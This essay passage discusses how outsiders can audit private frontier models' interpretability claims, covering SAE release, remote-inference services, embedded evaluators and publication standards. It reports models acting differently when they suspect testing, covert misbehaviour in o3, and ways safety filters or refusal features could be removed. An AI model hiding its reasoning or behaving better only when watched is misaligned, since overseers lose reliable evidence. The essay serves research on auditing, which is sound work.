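OpenAI left the model's size, architecture and training data out of its GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and safety implications of large-scale systems". Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, quote this passage and explain that even small disclosures can help rivals, who can aim for a published size and cheaply improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic gave similar reasons for withholding Claude 3 Sonnet's size.

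Publishing weights raises a safety concern because nobody can recall them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safety measures. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer who tries this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also warn that outsiders who study a company's safety filters learn how to get around them, and that a leak of this knowledge would help attackers.

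Cost can justify a company's decision not to host outsiders' experiments, but it hardly justifies withholding files. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may lack staff with the time and experience to set up the safeguards that outside access requires.

### What a dictionary gives away

Most of these reasons are weaker for an SAE on its own. It can't write text, so it can't replace the product. It does reveal how many dimensions the model's activations have, because each feature's direction has the same number. Its labels might show which dangerous concepts the developer monitors, and someone who stole the model's weights could use the labels to find and ablate the features behind refusals. A transcoder reveals more than an SAE because it is an approximate copy of one of the model's feed-forward layers.

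Size isn't much of an obstacle to publishing a dictionary. If each of Claude 3 Sonnet's activation vectors had 4,096 numbers (the real figure is private), its largest dictionary would contain about 275 billion numbers, or 550 gigabytes at two bytes each. Neuronpedia has published several times as much data.

The bigger problem is that an SAE takes activations as input, and only the model it was trained on can supply them. An outsider with only the dictionary could count its features and measure the angles between them. With dictionaries trained from several seeds, they could also check which features reappear. None of this would show whether a feature is related to a particular concept, such as a bridge.

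### Sending the experiment to the model

One solution is to leave the model where it is and send the experiment to it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service funded by the National Science Foundation, does this for experiments written with NNsight. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, a researcher wants to set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", which makes it continue with something like "lie" instead of "truth". It works like this:

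1. The researcher writes the change in Python on their own computer, which needs only an outline of the model without the weights.
2. NNsight records the operations without running them. The record states which activations to read, what to compute and where to write the result.
3. NNsight sends the record as a text file to a server that already has the model in memory.
4. The server runs the model, carries out the researcher's operations at the marked points, and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

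Researchers can run almost every experiment that a download allows, including ablation, patching and steering, by sending a file that describes the intervention to be run on the private model. Because the file describes the intervention exactly, a replicator can send the same one again and doesn't have to guess what the paper's prose meant.

NDIF serves open models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B, so for now it reduces the cost of studying large models but doesn't give researchers access to private ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the absence of GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, but say companies could adopt the system without revealing their weights. The server code is public. Anthropic had already built a tool called Garçon that lets its own staff inspect large models remotely. Garçon runs whatever code a user sends, so several users can't safely share one copy of the model.

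An interface like this can leak the weights even if it never returns them directly. Suppose that part of the model multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows. A user who reads the input and output at $d$ tokens can stack them into matrices $X$ and $Y$ and, provided that the inputs are independent, solve for the weights:

$$Y = XW \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = X^{-1}Y$$

With $d$ = 4,096, a text of about 3,000 words would be enough for the reconstruction. Casper and colleagues warn of similar reconstructions, but also point out that sharing a small subset of weights probably does little harm. A rule against sharing weights could therefore fail to protect a model while forbidding some sharing that is probably harmless. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to a particular request and having somebody else settle the dispute.

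A host could refuse to return both the inputs and outputs of the same matrix, or limit how much each user reads. But a transcoder trains on the inputs and outputs of a whole layer, usually for hundreds of millions of tokens, so strict limits would stop outsiders from training their own. Under another proposal, from the nonprofit OpenMined, outsiders develop their code on a mock version of the model, and the host then runs it on the real one. The host could check the code for leaks, but it would also see every test in advance.

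### Reading and setting named features

A narrower interface would accept text and return the strength of named features, or let the user change that strength. Anthropic's one-day Golden Gate Claude demo offered a small part of this, with one feature set to a strength Anthropic had chosen. A fuller version would let outsiders look for texts about bridges that don't activate the feature and unrelated texts that do, and compare steering it with steering random features. These tests could expose a flaw like the one in Llama's "coffee" feature, which was active on "coffin". They couldn't show what the dictionary misses or whether the feature depends on the random seed.

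Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has asked for a related kind of access because some models suspect they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with the organisation AVERI, uses Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as its main example. When Anthropic suppressed the internal directions related to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same whenever a company's own staff can.

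OpenAI has given Apollo somewhat deeper access, allowing it to edit the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These edits test the causal effect of what the model writes, but they don't examine its activations.

### Publishing activations or retired models

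A company could also publish the dictionary along with activations for a fixed set of texts. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, activations from one layer would take up about 8 gigabytes for a million tokens and about 4 terabytes for 500 million. Outsiders could then check feature labels, train probes with different categories (which is how the Othello result changed) or train a dictionary with another seed. They couldn't test causal claims, because that requires changing activations and running the rest of the model. The developer could also choose texts that make the dictionary look good, so ideally, outsiders would choose the texts after the developer has fixed the dictionary. No laboratory seems to have tried this with a commercial model.

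Releasing a retired model along with its dictionaries would make every check possible. The commercial reasons for secrecy weaken once customers have moved on, but the safety reasons don't, since anyone could still remove its safeguards with further training. The results would also arrive late. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) observes that researchers benefit from studying older models, but developers often make them unavailable. Bucknall and Trager recommend at least keeping old versions available through an interface.

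### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have mostly given deeper access to a few chosen organisations. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and could read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before answering). According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own information or leave the project without public notice.

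In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to host outside evaluators with employee-level access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions in reply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic then brought in six METR employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the company's first assessors.

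| Host | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February–March 2026 | METR | Internal models with raw chains of thought; non-public information | No company approval of the report, but redactions allowed |
| OpenAI, after a July 2026 security incident | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts; no queries to the main model | METR published a 91-page report |
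| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR employees | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people from Apollo, for four months | Models during training, evaluation and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce, for six weeks | Internal alignment evaluations | Transluce plans to share its findings with OpenAI and the public |

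*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the incident investigation, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the last two pilots. These projects concern risks and safeguards, not the replication of interpretability findings. An evaluator with access to a company's internal tools could perhaps replicate such findings, for example by running new text through a Claude dictionary. Everyone else would have to trust the evaluator's report, which is better than trusting only the developer, but they still couldn't rerun the work themselves.

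NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

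### How much access does a check need?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, where testers see only inputs and outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they can find faults but can't rule them out. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying faults. The model's explanations of its answers also tend not to match how it reached them.

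White-box access, which includes weights and activations, allows stronger tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence that the model does not tailor its answers than any number of sample conversations. But a failed classifier may mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong thing. In the Othello case, linear probes failed to find disc colour because the model tracked the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

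*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since they don't object to black-box tests as a starting point. But black-box access is almost useless for testing a claim about a feature, because the output doesn't show which features were active.

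Reading what a model writes may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic's internal probes found unspoken suspicion of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned such suspicion in only 0.8%. Outsiders can't check the 6.5% figure without the activations.

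Casper and colleagues also argue that companies can give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and contracts could bind them to secrecy as they do financial auditors.

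Bucknall and Trager are more cautious about what an interface can offer interpretability researchers. After reviewing published research and interviewing 12 researchers, they found that interpretability needs the deepest access, including the ability to read and change both weights and activations. One interviewee said "you'd need everything". Another thought that an interface could run causal tracing and return only a map of the important locations. A third objected that this would still reveal the number and size of the model's components.

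They recommend a research interface with output logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, related models of different sizes and more information about the model. The core interface doesn't include access to activations, so an outsider with everything on this list still couldn't test the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The omission made some sense in 2023, when most interpretability research used tiny models, but within a year Anthropic was publishing findings about a commercial model.

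Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels: black-box access only, which they equate with current best practice; limited access to internals, which can include activations; and full access. But Apollo notes that, under the same code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations where appropriate. Apollo proposes giving outsiders equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it.

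### What the host controls

With every hosted option, the company decides who gets access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute. Anthropic hadn't confirmed its reasons, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and UK officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

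Evaluators who are given access to a private model have an incentive to stay on good terms with the company. METR, which is unusually open about this, says that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected the design of its pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research, or a separate organisation, could decide who gets access.

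A host can also change or withdraw the model. After the July incident, METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Smaller changes could be harder to notice. If an experiment gives different results in January and June, the first result may have been a fluke, or the company may have updated the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to the same version after newer ones replace it. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a company prove which model produced a result without revealing its weights. These tools are still too inefficient for reliable use at this scale.

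## Should stronger claims require more to be released?

Companies decide which outsiders may study their private models, and researchers who work on open models mostly decide for themselves what to publish. The rules about sharing evidence are much the same for a claim that a feature is active on text about coffee as for a claim that a model is safe to deploy. Conferences and journals set these rules for the papers they publish, so the rules don't bind a laboratory that publishes on its own website.

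### What conferences and journals ask for

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules. Everyone who submitted a paper in 2026 had to fill in a checklist, answering each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justifying the answer in a sentence or two. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist. A "no" is usually not grounds for rejection, but reviewers can take the answers into account.

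Three of the NeurIPS questions matter for interpretability. Authors must state whether the claims in their abstract and introduction match their results, including how far the results are likely to generalise. They must also state whether others have the information needed to reproduce the main results. NeurIPS doesn't require code for this, but does require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". If the model is closed, other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results, even if only registered users get access. Authors also state whether they share code and data. NeurIPS encourages sharing, but reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open-source benchmark.

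Taken literally, the second of these rules would be a problem for a paper about Claude's internals. Registered users can read Claude's answers but not its activations, so they can't verify a claim about a feature. But NeurIPS lets researchers describe their own arrangements in such papers, and it's unclear whether a reviewer could reject a paper because the arrangements were too limited.

The conference's code of ethics goes further, asking authors who release artifacts to provide what others need to understand and audit them, such as code, software versions, weights and training settings (NeurIPS, 2026). But supplementary files can't exceed 100 megabytes, and one dictionary of about 25,000 features for GPT-2 Small takes up about 150 megabytes at four bytes per number. Authors who want to share even a small dictionary have to host it elsewhere, behind an anonymous link while the paper is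 under review.

ICLR and ICML, the other two large machine-learning conferences, have shorter rules. For its 2027 conference, ICLR encourages authors to submit code and to add a paragraph on reproducibility, but requires neither. Reviewers don't have to look at the code. ICML also lets reviewers decide whether to look at it, but its 2026 instructions add that easy availability of code counts in the decision to accept a paper. Withholding code can therefore hurt a paper's chances at ICML, though nobody outside the conference knows by how much.

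The most important question in the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* rule out bold statements without rigorous evidence and describe a certification for papers that reproduce earlier work and add something useful to it. TMLR also encourages authors to upload code or data whenever possible.

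ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for the main language processing conferences, has its own checklist, largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Authors fill it in to show that they follow good practice when using or creating research materials, and they discuss the limitations of their work in the paper.

None of these rules requires more materials for stronger claims, but some depend on the kind of contribution. In its datasets and evaluations track, NeurIPS requires authors to submit code and data in final form with the paper. A reviewer can therefore reject a paper that introduces an SAE benchmark because its code is missing, but can't reject a paper for missing code alone if it only uses the benchmark to explain how a model refuses requests.

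Other computer science conferences have tried different approaches. The artificial-intelligence conference IJCAI accepts proprietary code if others could rewrite the algorithm from its description, but reviewers may consider how much effort this would take. Under the *Open Science Policies* of the software-engineering conference ICSE, authors add a section stating whether their data are available, and their papers go through the same review either way.

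NeurIPS has also begun to reward people who check published results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge started in 2018 as a small experiment at ICLR. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official track, the first time it has had a dedicated place in a major machine-learning conference. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, researchers whose studies are accepted present them at the Sydney meeting alongside papers from the other tracks.

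### What laboratories do on their own websites

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where no conference checklist applies. Laboratories that publish this way choose what to release for each paper. They tend to release their methods and whatever they trained on open models, but withhold whatever they trained on commercial ones, as Anthropic did with its natural language autoencoders and OpenAI did with its dictionaries for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

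As a result, claims about the most widely used models come with the fewest released materials, although more depends on these claims than on claims about GPT-2.

### New proposals for auditing and disclosure

Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after a paper appears. They say useful checks are often posted in forum comments, chat servers and social-media threads, where other researchers struggle to find them. In one such comment, a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the logit difference, which is hard to reconcile with the original score of 87%. The researcher wasn't sure how to interpret the new numbers, and Lan and colleagues think such open questions should be more visible.

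Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post a replication, a failed experiment or a criticism of a single plot at any time. Users would turn recurring lessons into written guidelines, which others could dispute and revise. Software would record the experiments and assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as dubious and alert anyone following them. They also want developers to keep published checkpoints, training settings and logs under version control, so that an auditor can tell which version of a model a study used. Nobody has built this platform yet, and they acknowledge that it depends on researchers choosing to use it.

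To illustrate an audit, they invent a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors first fix the exact checkpoint, seeds, hardware, code version and test set, then repeat the main plots with fresh seeds and get similar results. But the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important parts of the model turn out to have a negligible or even negative effect, and the central claim fails. The auditors needed the artifacts to discover this, but the study would have passed if they had only repeated the plots.

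Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on a paper's argument rather than its files. They borrow a custom from economics, where researchers who make causal claims are expected to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data support a causal conclusion. A patching study, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't work by switching on a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it established the mechanism, although the score could be just as high if the assumption were false.

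To support this, they chose ten prominent papers, including the indirect-object study and Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. One person coded each paper on four questions:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 do so explicitly and 8 by implication; none also gives the basis for it |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
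| Do the researchers test whether an assumption is false? | 0 fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
| Do they use a validation score in place of stated assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The indirect-object and Claude papers are among the five in the last row. The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both about how such scores mislead people, and one of them was Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading patches.

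Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and don't claim that the results represent the whole field. Their larger follow-up is weaker than it sounds, because the two people who coded its 30 papers worked only from titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but such a section would rarely be visible there. The coders also disagreed a lot, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The number of papers that used a score in place of assumptions was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

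Under the rule they propose, authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each main assumption, they would provide a test, show how the conclusions change without it, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what happens to the conclusions if these assumptions fail. The indirect-object paper, for example, would have listed three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel one, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu unfairly criticise that paper for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' warning about parallel pathways, which came out a year later.

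Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, goes a step further and fixes in advance which control each kind of evidence has to beat. The test case is whether a model that explains an answer makes use of what actually caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When the models explained their answers afterwards, three of the four models tested gave the expert as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases. This doesn't show that the explanations ignored the expert's opinion, since a model could use it without mentioning it, so the study looks at activations:

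| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Other possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the model account for most of the effect | Those parts matter for any text | Parts of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Patching activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with neutral text of the same length |
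| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The model stores the cue without using it | A direction fitted in the same way after shuffling the cue labels |

Only the effect beyond the control counts as evidence:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{intervention on the cue}) - \Delta(\text{matched control})$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much each intervention changes the output. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the cue almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.95$), and changing it had a larger effect than changing a similar random direction in all three seeds. This would have looked like a success if the random direction had been the only control. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so at most 24–39% of it could have depended on the identity of the cue.

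Eftekharizadeh set the decision rules before looking at the test data and analysed each test set once. A claim that fails its control counts as "not established" rather than false, because the model could use the cue through an untested pathway. A fourth model passed on one measure, and Eftekharizadeh reports that pass with the complication that the real and control edits differed in size.

Quirke (2026), a co-author of Lan and colleagues' proposal, makes a related argument about attention heads in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Researchers often assign a role to a head if ablating it damages a behaviour, its activation contains the relevant information, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one head seemed to have such a role in adding and subtracting clock times, since restoring it at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage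 from ablating a group of five heads. When Quirke moved activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, compared with an equivalent rise of 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The activation seems to have carried general information about the prompt, not an instruction to add.

The proposals divide fairly cleanly between those about materials and those about reasoning:

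| Proposal | What it concerns | Could a company comply without sharing its model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Artifacts (fixed checkpoints, seeds and code) and reasoning (what each claim depends on) | Only in part |
| Lin and Liu | Reasoning: stating and testing assumptions | Yes |
| Eftekharizadeh | Reasoning: matched controls and rules set in advance | Yes |
| Quirke | Reasoning: whether weaker tests support a stronger claim | Yes |

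Anthropic could state the assumptions behind a claim about Claude, run every control and report the failures without publishing any files. Readers could then judge the argument much better, but they would still have to trust the numbers. A team that published its weights, code and data could still draw a conclusion that its experiments don't support.

### Matching the materials to the claim

None of these proposals specifies which materials should accompany a claim of a given strength. The scale below illustrates how that could work, but it is not an existing standard.

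| Type of claim | Example | What others need to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation in one model | "This feature is active on text about bridges" | The weights, or a way to read activations remotely; the dictionary and its settings; the texts and the scoring code |
| Mechanism in one model | "These heads choose the name that completes the sentence" | All of the above that applies, plus original and corrupted prompts, the ablation code and results for controls; several dictionaries if the claim names features |
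| Mechanism across models | "Language models of all sizes do this in the same way" | The same for every model, with exact versions and a list of the cases that failed or that nobody tried |
| Developmental claim | "This head forms early because the training text is repetitive" | Closely spaced checkpoints, the corpus in its original order, the training code and more than one training run |
| Claim used to judge a deployed model safe | "The model isn't hiding its goals from its evaluators" | Everything needed for the underlying claim, in the version that people will use; all test results and the decision rule set beforehand; if the weights stay private, independent evaluators with equivalent access |

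Only the first three rows are ordered from narrower to broader claims. A developmental claim needs different materials, because the finished model doesn't show when or why a head formed. The last row depends on how people use a claim, so even a simple observation belongs there if a company relies on it when deciding whether to release a model.

The reason for treating that row differently is the cost of being wrong. Lan and colleagues appeal to high stakes in general terms, and a rough calculation makes the idea more precise. Suppose a claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong, an outside check would catch the error with probability $c$, and acting on the error would cost $L$. The check is then worth

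$$p \times c \times L$$

If a claim has a 0.2 chance of being wrong ($p$) and a check has a 0.5 chance of catching the error ($c$), the check is worth a tenth of the loss the error could cause. If a mistaken claim about GPT-2 would waste a month of another researcher's time, it is worth spending about three days to make the claim checkable. If a mistaken safety claim would do a thousand times as much damage, it is worth spending a thousand times as much work. These probabilities are invented, but when two claims are equally likely to be wrong, the one that could do more damage is worth more effort to check.

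### Four published claims on this scale

Kevin Wang and co-authors found the indirect-object circuit, a mechanism in one model, GPT-2 Small. GPT-2's weights were already public, so others could rescore the circuit under different ablations. The choice of ablation turned out to change the result, so the scale would mainly require releasing the prompts and the scoring code. It wouldn't require a statement about whether the circuit includes every pathway the model uses, which Lin and Liu find missing. That is a gap in the argument, and releasing more files wouldn't fill it.

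Quirke, of the AI company Martian, claims that the three usual tests don't show that a head carries a computation into new prompts, and tested this in three open models on five kinds of task. Because the claim covers several models, the paper should, under the scale, state which of the 15 combinations of model and task it tested. Quirke reports that the full transfer test ran in roughly 8 of them, and that one later test on Llama was invalid, so it counts neither for nor against the claim. Anyone can download the three models, but a replicator would also need Quirke's handmade prompts, because the conclusion depends on comparing closely matched ones.

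Tigges, Hanna and colleagues claimed that EleutherAI's Pythia models keep using the same methods throughout training, even when individual attention heads change roles. EleutherAI had already published the checkpoints, the training text and the order in which the models saw it, which is most of what researchers need to test a claim about how models change during training. Repeated training runs are available only for models with up to 410 million parameters. For the larger models in the study, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters, researchers can check what happened in one run but not whether another run would go the same way.

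Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. This finding belongs in the last row because it affects how far anyone should trust the model's good behaviour in tests. Outsiders have the method but not Claude's activations or the autoencoders trained on them. Of the four claims, this one has the most serious consequences, and outsiders have the fewest of the materials needed to check it.

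### The case for asking for more

Lan and colleagues argue that people who might use interpretability in hospitals, vehicles or finance can't tell which claims to trust unless somebody can audit them. They say leading researchers check their own work rigorously, but the wider field lacks this assurance. Internal checks may well be good, but readers can't see them. Outsiders could revise the claims about Othello-GPT and ROME only because the relevant materials were public.

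Researchers who make a strong claim, such as announcing an important mechanism, gain attention and influence, but other people bear much of the harm if the mechanism turns out not to exist. Asking these researchers to release more shifts some of that burden back to them, and they know the experiment best. This argument does not appear in any of the 2026 proposals.

Checking has also become easier now that AI agents can do much of the work, so each published file is more useful than it was a few years ago. But an agent can do little with a paper whose model and dictionary are private.

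### Objections and replies

Lan and colleagues discuss the worry that strict standards would slow exploration in a young, fast-changing field, by discouraging new techniques or becoming outdated. They agree that free-form work was right for interpretability's early years, but think the field has now learned enough to begin setting minimal, revisable standards. They argue that methods such as patching and steering have lasted, much as good programming habits outlast particular tools. They point to biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum that a study of gene activity must report. Requiring more for stronger claims would also ease part of the worry, because exploratory work usually makes modest claims. Someone who finds a curious feature in an afternoon would need to share little more than the texts they used and the name of the dictionary.

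Other critics could object that the rules would favour rich groups, though none of the proposals discusses this. A university team that studies how a 7-billion-parameter model learns can't afford to train it ten times. Most of the scale, however, requires files that the study has already produced. The exceptions are extra dictionaries, dense checkpoints and repeated training runs, which are expensive, and a team that can't afford them could claim only what happened in its one run. NeurIPS already allows papers to omit error bars when computing them would be too expensive. Secrecy also favours rich groups, since a university team can't buy access to Claude's activations.

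A stronger objection is that release rules might lead private laboratories to publish less. If Anthropic had been obliged to publish Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights along with its circuit-tracing papers, it would probably have published neither, and others might not have built the open tools that followed. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how release rules affect what companies publish. But a strict conference rule would probably just lead companies to publish on their own websites, where the rule doesn't apply. They would have less reason to do so if the conference accepted tests by independent evaluators in place of published weights.

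Releasing materials also doesn't make an explanation unique or true. Lan and colleagues cite research in which several different circuits match the same behaviour equally well. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations. In the simplest version, where every feature was equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Someone could publish that SAE with its code, seeds and data, and every number would reproduce even though nearly all of its features were wrong. This is a good argument against treating release as a sign of quality, but a weak one for secrecy, because Korznikov and colleagues found similar weaknesses in SAEs for real language models only by studying open ones.

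Rules can also become a formality. Lin and Liu worry that authors would paste in standard paragraphs about assumptions, and Lan and colleagues worry that a completed checklist would give readers a false sense of rigour. Releasing code could become a formality too at conferences where reviewers don't have to open it. Requiring code does little unless somebody runs it, so conferences that require it should probably also organise reruns, as STAI-X did in 2026.

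Some researchers may feel that practical results are enough. If steering a feature reliably makes a model more polite, they may not care whether the feature is the model's own concept of politeness. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "reliably" and test it under realistic conditions. Lin and Liu would exempt such work from their rule if the researchers describe what they did and avoid causal language.

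### Weaker wording in place of more materials

One alternative to demanding files is to narrow the claim. Under TMLR's criteria, authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by claiming less, and a researcher who can't share the materials could do the same. "Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge with this feature" would become "in one dictionary that Anthropic trained, this feature's strongest activations were on text about the bridge". This takes no extra work, doesn't discourage companies from publishing, and gives readers a more precise account of what the researchers observed.

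Weaker wording makes sense when the evidence is thin, for example when a claim about a feature rests on one dictionary trained with a single seed. It makes less sense when the evidence is strong but private. If Anthropic tested a feature thoroughly with several dictionaries that it can't share, then wrote that the feature "may" represent the bridge, readers would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was unsure. It would be more accurate to keep the wording that the evidence supports and add who can check it, for example "only Anthropic staff can repeat this test". ICSE's data availability section is close to this. NeurIPS publishes its checklist answers with each paper, but after the references, where few readers are likely to look. A sentence in the abstract would be harder to miss.

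Careful wording helps less when a company uses a claim to decide whether a model is safe to release. The company acts on the claim however cautiously it words the paper, and most of the people affected will never read the paper. If the evidence has to stay private, the nearest substitute for publishing it is to let people outside the company run their own tests on the version of the model it plans to release and publish what they find.
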